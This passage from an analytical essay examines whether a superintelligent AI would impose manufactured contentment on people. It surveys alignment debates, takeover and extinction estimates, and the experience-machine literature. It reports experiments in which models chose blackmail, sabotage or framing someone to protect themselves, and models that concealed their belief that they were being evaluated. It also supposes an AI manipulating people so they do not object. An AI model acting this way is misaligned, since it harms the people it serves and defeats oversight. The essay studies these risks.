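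Loosemore's prediction that the machine would repair itself is the weakest part of his case. An AI judges a proposed redesign by the goals it already has. An AI that pursues pleasure would expect a successor that listened to protests to produce less of it, so it would have no reason to build one.

### Petersen's argument from coherence

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues only that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows, because of how an AI would have to acquire its goals. His paper, *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the difficulty of specifying any complex goal in advance. Even an instruction to maximise paperclips leaves open whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether something is still a paperclip when nobody is left to clip paper with it. If paperclips have to be potentially useful, the instruction becomes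 much less dangerous. One could similarly ask whether happiness still counts when the person has no life to be happy about.

An AI with complex goals would therefore have to learn them. This is puzzling, because if the AI revises its final goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen replies that people do revise their final goals. Scrooge, for example, comes to value warm company over money and is better for it. People make vague goals more specific by looking for coherence among all their beliefs and desires, any of which they may revise. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would have to do the same.

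Coherence alone would not make an AI ethical. Petersen acknowledges the objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. He thinks a superintelligence would also have certain beliefs that, together with coherence, lead to ethical behaviour, and he starts with beliefs about its own future. Derek Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, though he cares about it in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. Sharon Street worked out what such a person's life would be like. Her character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic, knowing that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen takes this to show that a coherent plan requires a kind of cooperation with one's future selves.

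Cooperating with one's future selves is still a long way from caring about other people. An AI and all its later versions could agree to give everyone the drip. The argument is also weakest when the goal is simple, a case Petersen treats as a separate problem. Raising a satisfaction score is a simple goal in this sense, and an AI that had come to want this would have much less to work out.

### Language models that grasp what people mean

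Language models changed this dispute because developers do not write the models' goals as formulas. The models are neural networks, which Loosemore thought were the existing systems most like his swarm relaxation designs. He was closer to what happened, at least on architecture, than the people he criticised.

Barnett distinguishes two meanings of "understanding human values." An AI could understand them privately and stay silent or lie, or developers could have a function they can consult that openly shows how good or bad an outcome is. MIRI's writers called the task of producing such a function "value identification" and expected it to be difficult. Barnett argues that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, came close to an adequate solution because it judged outcomes nearly as well as an average person and generally did what users intended instead of what they literally said. He does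 not claim that it cared about human values, only that people could soon use such a model as the value function for another machine, and that MIRI's writers should therefore think alignment is easier than they had thought.

The usual reply was that Barnett had misread them. Nate Soares of MIRI recalled people arguing that an AI could obviously work out human values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett had anticipated this reply, and he has a good case on the history. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a talk the following year, he described the cauldron-filling broom in *Fantasia* as a fairly realistic picture of AI, and the broom goes wrong because its goal was badly specified. Bensinger also conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with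 language so early.

Two other replies matter more for a custodian AI. The first is that edge instantiation is also a problem for a learned value function, because a powerful AI searching for the highest rating would find the function's mistakes. GPT-4 would have rated the drip as bad, but it might have given a detailed description of a happy life a high rating even if that life was an illusion.

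The other reply is that an AI should aim at people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, rather than at their present judgements. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to require this before admitting progress. He points to Yudkowsky's own essay about wishes, in which someone asks a device to get their mother out of a burning building and it throws her out. An AI can know that the mother should come out alive and unhurt, or reject the drip, without any extrapolation. The higher standard matters in subtler cases where ordinary judgements are likely to conflict, such as when an AI slowly changes what people want and leaves them glad of it.

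The remaining question is whether the AI would care that it was a mistake. Barnett grants in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality while having quite different goals. He finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that alignment generalises well, as we would expect it to in a person. Experiments can test at least part of this explanation.

### Whether trained values carry over

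In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested it on older versions of the company's model, Claude. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can protect itself or advance its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an option 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

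A much smaller set of quite different conversations worked just as well. In these, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model never practised resisting temptation itself. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on close copies of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

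These results give Barnett some support, since lessons learned in one setting did change conduct in another. They also show that a model can learn to pass a test without acquiring the general disposition the test was meant to detect. Kutasov and colleagues found a further gap, close to the one Bensinger described, in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and even Opus 4.5 did so. Such a model has learned what Claude is supposed to value but does not fully answer as Claude. Answers to questions are weaker evidence than conduct, but Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

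Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception. The best methods still worked on a benchmark the systems had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the same examples of good behavior are evidently compatible with more than one set of values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, and the models could adopt different values depending on which documents about their intended values they had trained on beforehand.

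The most recent assessment, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less encouraging. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May experiments, which showed that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. But it suggests that developers have to work for good generalisation each time, rather than getting it by default as Barnett expected.

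Training a chatbot and hoping that its values will hold when it becomes a custodian AI running the world would be a far larger step than any of these. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to teaching a network to recognise ordinary forks and then showing it a wooden one with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table.

### An observation that would separate knowing from caring

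An AI that cares about what people mean will give the same answers to questions about ethics as one that only knows what they mean. The two will also behave alike whenever doing what people want produces the best score. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary what people want while keeping the scoring fixed.

In a hypothetical test, an AI looks after two elderly residents and has learned to value their satisfaction ratings. Each resident's brother has just died, and hiding the death would keep her rating two points higher. One resident has always insisted on hearing bad news, while the other has asked the staff to spare her. The experimenter first asks the AI which of them would object to being deceived, and its correct answer shows that it knows. If it then hides the deaths from both, this knowledge made no difference to what it did. If it tells the resident who wanted to know and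 accepts the lower rating, her wishes influenced its choice beyond their effect on the rating.

Researchers already use comparisons of this form. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Owain Evans describes asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Changing one detail revealed an influence on the answer that Claude had not disclosed.

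An AI that wanted to appear caring could pass the test with the residents if it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. They used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful as a check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

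The experimenter would therefore need evidence from inside the model that it thought the residents were real and that no one would find out. Better evidence would come from changing only the model's internal representation of what a resident wants and seeing whether its plan changed. Even if the model clearly passed, it would have done so while people could still correct it or switch it off. A custodian AI would know that people could no longer do either, and an experimenter can only try to make a model believe this about itself.

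## The view that even slight care would respect what people want

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that an AI might seize power and still care a little about the people it seized power from. He thinks such an AI would want existing people to get what they actually want, not just to score high on satisfaction, and would drop any plan for helping them that they hated. If he is right, the AI would not put anyone on a dopamine drip, even if it cared more about almost everything else in the universe. Soares doubts this, and the two argued about it at length online in 2023.

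### The argument from human kindness

Christiano argues from how people treat animals. People like having cows around, but they also care slightly about whether actual cows get what those cows want, and they try not to do things to them that the cows would find crazy if they understood. People do kill cows, but only when they gain something worthwhile by it. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weaker agents exist. As he reads them, Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He asks why they are so confident, given that the only intelligent species we know of is at least a million times kinder than that.

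Humans are only one species, which is a small sample and could be a biased one. If humans predicted that their AI would like art because they like art themselves, the prediction would be worthless, since they thought to ask about art only because they like it. Christiano replies that kindness is different because any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI was going to kill it, so humans aren't asking about kindness just because they happen to be kind. This addresses the bias, but the sample is still small. He thinks the arguments against expecting kindness could lower the chance of a slightly kind AI to about 50% or somewhat lower, but not to nearly zero.

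Yudkowsky puts the chance close to zero and supports this with a list of about ten accidents that made humans kind. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep explicit track of favours and kinship, and understood other people by empathising with them. Christiano draws the opposite lesson from the list, arguing that if ten separate things each push a mind towards kindness, there are probably others, and an AI's training could include some of its own. AI systems learn by imitating people who are often kind, and kindness is a good way to earn reward.

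He does find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers will keep training AIs after the AIs become clever enough to notice when kindness doesn't benefit them. But this training would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in it, and a preference that uses a trillionth of an AI's resources would hardly be a disadvantage.

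The treatment of farm animals is a problem for the optimistic view that slight care would be enough. Humanity spends something on animal welfare but far more on meat, milk and eggs, so its slight kindness does cows little good. Vladimir Nesov answers this objection in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025). He argues that farm animals suffer because farmers get something out of them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for people. He thinks a fairer comparison is with a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that humans could leave in peace while giving up very little and taking no risk. This reply works well if the AI only wants people to get what they want, but less well if it values their satisfaction scores. That AI does have a use for people, because it gets scores from them much as a farmer gets milk from cows, and it would have the same sort of reason to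 manage them for yield.

### Why a trillionth might be enough

In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano calculated that a trillionth, for humanity today, would be about $100 a year in total. Most societies would spend more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

An AI that owned the solar system could do a lot for people with a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly twenty times as much power as human civilisation now uses. Nesov estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If each had a hundred billion stars, like ours, a trillionth of the stars would be 400 million. Supporting people would therefore take a small share of the AI's resources. Like Greenblatt, Christiano thinks the AI would mostly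 lose time, and he guesses more like a month than a year.

The strength of the AI's motive could still affect how people live. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources, much less than keeping the Earth intact. An AI willing to use only that much might choose the copies, and the digital people would live in whatever surroundings it ran for them.

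Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI would not spare the Earth merely because doing so took few resources. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. That is like asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 out of $170 billion, which he can afford but won't send unless he wants to. Even if he spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, far fewer than the number of possible purchases. But Yudkowsky was arguing against people who expect an AI to spare the Earth without caring about it, and Christiano's AI does care. Humanity would also not be a random choice for an AI that had learned from human writing.

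An agent can care slightly about something and still devote no resources to it. Suppose an AI has resources *R*, gives *x* to people and uses the rest for its own projects, and gives people's share a weight *w* of one trillionth. If it maximises *w* log *x* + (1 − *w*) log(*R* − *x*), it does best at *x* = *wR*, so people get a trillionth of everything. If it maximises *wx* + (1 − *w*)(*R* − *x*), people get nothing, because each unit is worth more to it elsewhere. One critic of Greenblatt compared the second AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who doesn't give apples 1% of the pantry just because they are worth 1% as much to him. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means a willingness to make small sacrifices. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He is probably right about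 people, but whether AIs would resemble them in this respect is part of the dispute.

A reader of the Redwood notes described an AI that would spare people without being generous to them. It loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 10 for each star it lets humans use and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would give up the solar system rather than kill eight billion people, because killing them would lose it eight billion points. But it would never hand over a spare star, and people would get only what they needed to stay alive and "plausibly happy". The reader thinks this AI is very unlikely, but it is a good model of a custodian AI. Because it would set aside so little for people, much would depend on what it counted as happy.

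Nesov expects people to do much better than this. If a superintelligence keeps humanity alive at all, he sees no reason for it to look after people badly, since it would have all the skill it needs and matter would be its only scarce resource. He expects people to be permanently powerless but otherwise to live about as well as their small share of resources allows. He even takes into account the danger that the AI could solve so many of their problems that they have no meaningful challenges left. The weak point in his argument is that the AI would look after people well by its own standard, and Soares's main objection is that this standard would probably not be ours.

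### Soares on pseudokindness

Soares accepts that an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way would give them a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He uses the term "pseudokindness" for caring, in some sense, about satisfying the preferences of weaker agents, because he thinks "kindness" carries too much baggage. An AI could be pseudokind in many ways. It could grant wishes, in which case perhaps only the most careful people would come through alive and well. It could go by what people say they want, what they choose, or what they would want after long thought, and these can differ a great deal. An AI satisfying a baby's preferences would have to decide whether that includes letting the baby grow up. Soares thinks the AI could work out which answers humans would favour, but he sees no reason for it to favour the same ones.

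Christiano thought this made helping people sound much harder than it is. He argued that if we try to help some creatures and they really dislike what we are doing, we try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians might press on, but he thought most people would ask the creatures what they wanted and wouldn't kill them if they objected.

Soares replied that he was imagining people whose preferences are not very consistent, rather than people who hated the help. An AI could ruin such people without ever overriding them, because they would endorse every step and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen to go. He observed that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some might commit to them permanently if they had the power to.

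He also denies that humans are pseudokind. If we met a young alien civilisation, he thinks we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than fulfil its existing desires. He might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. Helpers like to reshape those they help, which undermines the argument that caring for people would take few of an AI's resources. An AI may be willing to devote a trillionth of its resources to people as they are, but still prefer to use the same amount on slightly altered people. It will then choose the altered people, however many resources it has, for the same reason that edge instantiation favours tiny smiley faces. If it cares about contentment, the obvious alteration is to make people easier to please.

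Another participant asked why a helper unsure what some aliens wanted couldn't just leave them alone. This suggestion has merit, because leaving them alone doesn't require a theory of what they want. But an AI that aims to satisfy preferences will treat every unmet preference as something it could improve, and leaving people alone leaves many unmet.

Oliver Habryka, who joined the discussion on Soares's side, doubts that an AI would keep the idea of a weaker agent's preferences once it had thought hard about it. Someone who stops caring about the gods in the sky doesn't feel that they have given up a value, because they no longer think "gods" describes anything. One reply was that an AI could choose actions that look good on most of the things the idea might turn into. Someone trying to help fish might not know whether to care about their pleasure, their natural surroundings or not interfering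 with them, but killing them is worse than the alternatives on all three. This reply works well against killing but less well against manufactured contentment, because a tank of drugged fish could come out best on pleasure even though it does badly on the other two. The AI would leave the fish in the river only if it gave those two enough weight.

### Ways of caring slightly and wrongly

Soares said the exchange was shifting him somewhat towards the view that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers", rather than kill them. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 for this. In the comments on his earlier post, he had already called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he does not count it as survival if the AI replaces humanity with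 an optimised facsimile.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a longer list of ways an AI's slight care could go wrong in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suppose an AI has picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant wishes without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might build people a small world and fulfil their spiteful wishes as faithfully as their loving ones, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people, give them equal weight, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. It might put digitised humans in a simulation where the first to master the environment became permanent dictators. Or it might let humanity grow and change,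 but steer the changes to suit its own odd preferences.

Of the examples Yudkowsky and Soares list, only the steering is much like manufactured contentment, and they do not say that the people steered would be content. The list is evidence that slight care could go wrong, but not that it would lead to manufactured contentment. Their point about how preferences interact is more relevant. Humans who want to preserve nature would probably still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that chew through living flesh, or at least give the victims an anaesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change some things about them.

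Leaving out a single value could spoil the result. They imagine an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty and therefore repeats the same best day forever. They consider this case implausible, because developers skilled enough to get everything else right would almost surely have kept the AI from acting until they had finished.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the items on their list as examples, not predictions. Both expect an AI takeover to kill everyone, so it is a misreading to cite either of them as predicting a population of contented captives. Soares guesses that the range of things an AI might care about is so wide that it wouldn't even keep people to warp them, though he was not sure he would put the probability of this above 90%.

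### How Greenblatt reaches his estimates

Greenblatt is more hopeful about survival. In his 2025 notes, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of people to die, based on three causes of death.

Industrial growth is the largest risk. He begins with a roughly 70% chance that the AI has a small motive to spare people and that this motive is enough. He then allows for a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, and for the possibility that the AI doesn't want to grow quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. An active wish to kill people, or to do something that amounts to killing them, adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. If growth does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter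 of people, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to his overall figure of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes together. The expected share of people who die is therefore about half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

He counts rewiring people without their consent as death, so the most drastic kinds of manufactured contentment fall under cases where an AI actively wants to do something to people. He therefore gives them less than an 8% chance, since that figure also covers AIs that simply want people dead. His estimates don't address how survivors would live, and he notes that some people might survive but suffer something as bad as death or worse. He also guesses that trade with other powerful parties accounts for about 60% of the case for slight caring and the AI's own preferences for 40%,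 so much of his hope for survival doesn't depend on the AI being kind.

One critic worried that people who hear of a 50% chance of death will picture the other 50% as a small utopia. The critic asked why an AI that can have a trace of human kindness could not also have a trace of the human enjoyment of arbitrary power over others. Christiano replied that he had never ruled this out. He finds it entirely plausible that an AI would care about people in ways that conflict with their preferences, and disputes only the claim that it would probably not care about them at all.

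The reader who proposed the points system also expects nearly all surviving concern to be degenerate, meaning that crude simulated people who praise the AI would satisfy it. The reader puts this at 99% of cases but admits the number is made up. In those cases there would be no custodian AI, because that goal doesn't require living people.

This is a reasonable prediction about an AI that searches for whatever scores highest on its idea of a human, but less so about one whose concern works as it does in a decent person. One participant in the 2023 exchange said that a nice person isn't trying to be maximally nice. Such a person has no score that they could raise by creating a crowd of flattering simulations.

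### Asking people and stopping if they object

Christiano and Soares mainly disagree about a rule that Christiano thinks almost all kind helpers would follow: ask people what they want and stop if they object. He regards this as an ordinary part of caring about someone. Soares can believe that a goal as simple as granting all of people's wishes within a budget could arise by chance. He is much more sceptical that a goal of doing right by people, in a way humans would find reasonable, would arise that way.

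In Christiano's favour, the rule is short, would work for aliens as well as humans, and doesn't require the helper to know what is good for anyone. It also appears throughout human writing, from medical ethics to etiquette about offering food, so an AI that learned from that writing would have encountered it often.

People don't consistently respect what others want. One of Greenblatt's critics imagined a planet whose inhabitants sincerely believe that the best future is to build a paperclip maximiser and let it turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. They would strongly object to any interference. The critic predicts that a significant faction of humans would demand violent intervention anyway, which seems right.

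History also gives a reason to doubt that the rule comes naturally. Another commenter argued that modern people are fairly good at caring for one another because victims of bad care have pushed back for thousands of years, with enough power to make their helpers listen. People under a custodian AI would have no such power. Christiano can answer that human kindness extends to creatures that never had any. That is true, but people decide how to treat cows without consulting them. The rule seems natural enough that no one should be nearly certain an AI would lack it, but humans seem to follow it too unreliably for anyone to count on an AI having it.

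Whether asking would help depends on whether the AI wants a particular answer. Christiano's helper doesn't, so if the creatures refuse its help, it loses nothing it cared about and has no reason to persuade them. But suppose a custodian AI with a welfare measure expects a treatment to raise someone's satisfaction from six to nine, and it can't go ahead if she objects. It now has a reason to make sure she doesn't object. It could ask on a bad day, describe the treatment attractively, offer something worse first, or spend a year changing what she wants. A rule against overriding her objections allows all of this unless it also forbids influencing her answer. If the AI cares only that nobody objects, that is just another proxy, which it could satisfy by sedating people.

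Asking people honestly what they want can also go wrong, as Soares's teenagers suggest. Suppose we could measure how far a person's outlook has moved, and that someone will accept any change of up to one unit from her current outlook but refuse anything larger. The AI offers her ten one-unit changes, with full information about each. She accepts them all and ends up ten units from where she began, although she would have refused a single change of that size.

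The AI could prevent this by asking her at the start about the whole series of changes. But the same test would block much of ordinary growing up, since few ten-year-olds would agree to develop their parents' tastes. Neither the person at the start nor the person at the end is obviously the right one to ask, so Soares would rather consult people's extrapolated volition. Christiano thinks an AI needn't go that far merely to avoid outcomes that people consider as bad as death, and he is right, because most people would refuse the electrodes if the AI asked them today. But an AI that wanted them to agree could ask for a much smaller change today and work toward the rest over decades.

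## The view that contentment is enough, and the experience machine objection

Most people would refuse the electrodes, but a hedonist can answer that they would be refusing something good for them. If hedonism is true, an AI that keeps a person in steady pleasure gives them an excellent life, whatever the source of the pleasure. For decades most philosophers thought that Nozick's experience machine had refuted this view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the thought experiment led ethics textbooks to present hedonism as plainly false. Experiments since 2010 have made the objection look much less decisive.

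### The hedonists' case

Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, starts from the idea that nothing can benefit or harm a being unless it affects how that being's experience feels. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *O dwóch zarzutach przeciwko hedonizmowi* ("On Two Objections to Hedonism"), gives an example that makes this plausible. Suppose that the people she takes for friends think she is a conceited fool. Out of kindness, they pretend to like her, and they do it so well that she dies an old woman without suspecting. Her days felt exactly as they would have with sincere friends, and it is hard to say at what moment she was worse off.

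Many people still feel that she missed something. Roger Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), which defends hedonism, compares a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and enjoys her life with someone whom a machine gives exactly the same experiences from birth. Hedonists have to say that the two lives are equally good for the people living them, and Crisp accepts that most of us disagree.

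He answers that we should distrust this reaction because evolution explains it. On Fletcher's (2007) reconstruction of the argument in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, we have reason to doubt that accomplishment and authenticity are really valuable because evolution can explain why we value them. De Lazari-Radek adds that our ancestors survived by putting long-term goals ahead of immediate pleasures, so we have a strong need for goals. In a world where a machine met every need forever, nobody would have to save for old age or fight poverty, but we would still feel that it was wrong to give such projects up. She also suspects that we admire the novelist for what the novelist contributes to the world, which would make the novelist's life morally better without making it better for her.

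The evolutionary argument gives hedonists less support than they want, because evolution also explains why we value pleasure, which steered our ancestors towards food and sex. A hedonist can reply that we know from the feeling itself that pain is bad, whatever produced it. That is a good reason to think that pleasure and pain matter, but not to think that nothing else does.

Hedonists have a stronger argument when they ask how much things other than pleasure matter. One commenter on a blog post by Crisp asked what knowledge would be valuable enough to outweigh a severe migraine and couldn't think of any. Many people would probably accept the migraine to learn what happened to a missing relative. But most knowledge isn't worth that much pain, and a view on which knowledge counted only as a tie-breaker would have nearly the same practical implications as hedonism.

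David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks future people could be vastly happier than anyone alive, but he does not want to give everyone electrodes. In BLTC's *Superhappiness*, he calls wireheading "effective but indiscriminate" because it makes people feel wonderful whatever is going on around them. Similarly, stimulating one region of the brain makes everything seem hilarious, but he thinks it would be better to have a keener sense of humour and still find some things funnier than others. He would raise people's whole range of mood genetically, so that they still had better and worse moments and responded to events. He expects such people to be more involved with each other, since the happiest people now tend to have the fullest social lives and depressed people tend to withdraw. He also wants them to keep the critical judgement that people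 lose in mania. A custodian AI that aimed for a high pleasure score would have no particular reason to preserve any of this.

### Nozick's argument

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. You could choose your experiences from a large library, and once inside you would believe that everything was really happening. In the first version, you came out every two years to choose your experiences for the next two. In a 1989 version, you stayed in for life. Other people could use the machines too, so you would not have to stay out to look after them. His argument against hedonism runs roughly as follows.

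1. If only the way experiences feel from the inside made a life go well, life in the machine would be the best possible life, or at least tie for best.
2. Most people who consider it judge that it would not be.
3. The best explanation of their judgement is that something besides experience makes a life go well.
4. Therefore something besides experience makes a life go well, and hedonism is false.

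The third step makes this an inference to the best explanation. Without it, the argument would infer what is valuable directly from what most people value, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this inference is invalid. Most people value wealth, for example, but nobody is wrong merely for not valuing it.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine would confine people to a man-made reality, and many want contact with something deeper.

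He also considered improved machines, one that transforms you into whatever sort of person you would like to be and another that produces in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He thought people would still object that the machines were living their lives for them. In the 1989 version he added a case without a machine, saying that few of us would want our children to have happy lives that depended on deceptions they never noticed, with critics who secretly sneered at their work, unfaithful partners, and children of their own who only pretended to love them.

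Nozick held that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it. His objection to the experience machine therefore still applies if a custodian AI removes people's own objection to it. A desire theorist who thinks the machine is bad only because people object to it would then have no complaint.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* uses a cruder machine to argue against programming an AI to maximise pleasure. Scientists offer to give you the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life and to launch you into deep space so fast that nobody can ever interfere. Most people he asks say no, and he concludes that they want more than pleasure. Some commenters on his post said they would accept a version with varied experiences, and one predicted that the streets would be empty if such machines were easily available. Even if Muehlhauser is right about what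 people want, hedonists can still hold that only pleasure is good for them. His machine is therefore a better argument against imposing bliss on people than against hedonism.

### Fear of change, distrust of machines and duties to others

People might refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. One is status quo bias, an undue preference for things as they are. De Lazari-Radek describes an experiment in which researchers gave some students coffee mugs and asked how much they would sell them for. These students wanted more than twice what other students thought a mug was worth. People may overvalue the lives they already have in the same way when Nozick offers to exchange them for life in the machine.

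Distrust of technology could also explain why people refuse the machine. L. W. Sumner asked what would happen in a power cut. Nozick stipulates that the machine works, but nobody has ever used a machine that couldn't fail, and it is hard to know what we would choose in a world so unlike ours. The tank and electrodes may also frighten people. When Dan Weijers, a philosopher then at Victoria University of Wellington, asked students to explain their answers, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that conflicted with the description, such as doubts that it would work properly.

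Others refused because of their responsibilities. In Guido Löhr's 2018 study, philosophers said they could not ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad. Nozick had told readers to set such concerns aside, but people may not be able to do this on request, and they can easily confuse what is best for them with what they ought to do.

Preferring the life one already has may not be a mistake. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that it can be rational to favour valuable things that already exist over better replacements. For example, a person who refuses to swap her friends for more entertaining ones seems sensible. This defends people who refuse to enter the experience machine, but it does not support Nozick's objection, because someone who had grown up inside a machine would have just as good a reason to stay there.

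### What the experiments found

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested the influence of the status quo by asking people whether they would leave the machine instead of whether they would enter it. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that because of a mix-up your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave versions of this to groups of 24 students. Among those who were told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay in the machine. The figure was 87% when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another group, who were told that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", 59% stayed.

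With 24 people in a group, the margin of error on a figure near 50% is about 20 percentage points either way, so only the prison version clearly differs from the rest. De Brigard also did not ask any group Nozick's original question. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, notes that De Brigard's scenarios still involve status quo bias, but in the machine's favour. Basil Smith added that unplugging would mean losing everyone you know. Even so, about half of De Brigard's students chose to leave for a life they knew nothing about. His results undermine the claim that nearly everyone refuses machines because they value reality, but they are also some evidence that many people do value it.

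Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he reports surveying first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original scenario, 66 preferred reality. Others read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality permanently, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else, and about 55% of these 77 students chose the machine.

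That is about 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's scenario. In later slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes about 16 of these points to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. The wording about choice seems to have mattered less. In an earlier version, people in the machine really made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students (60%) chose it for Boris. In the later version, people only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and 55% chose it. The samples are too small to show whether this difference is real.

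Rowland objects that Boris's life in the machine is much more enjoyable than his real one, so people who chose the machine might still value reality. Suppose people value a life by its pleasure, plus a bonus, *r*, if it is real. They will choose the machine whenever its extra pleasure is greater than *r*. To test whether *r* is zero, Rowland made the two lives equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 (about 90%) said that Boris should choose reality.

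The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because it did not let people answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated the complaint by asking participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018) raises a deeper difficulty. A person who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should still choose reality when doing so loses no pleasure, because there is a 1% chance that reality matters. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people aren't certain that reality is worthless, but it provides almost no evidence of how much of it they would trade for pleasure.

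The results of studies like De Brigard's and Weijers's fit together fairly well if most people give reality some value but would give it up for enough pleasure. That would count against hedonism, which gives reality no value at all, and against the view that a life of illusion could never be worth choosing. Stevenson (2018) reports, in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, that hedonists have used such studies to argue that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism, but that goes too far.

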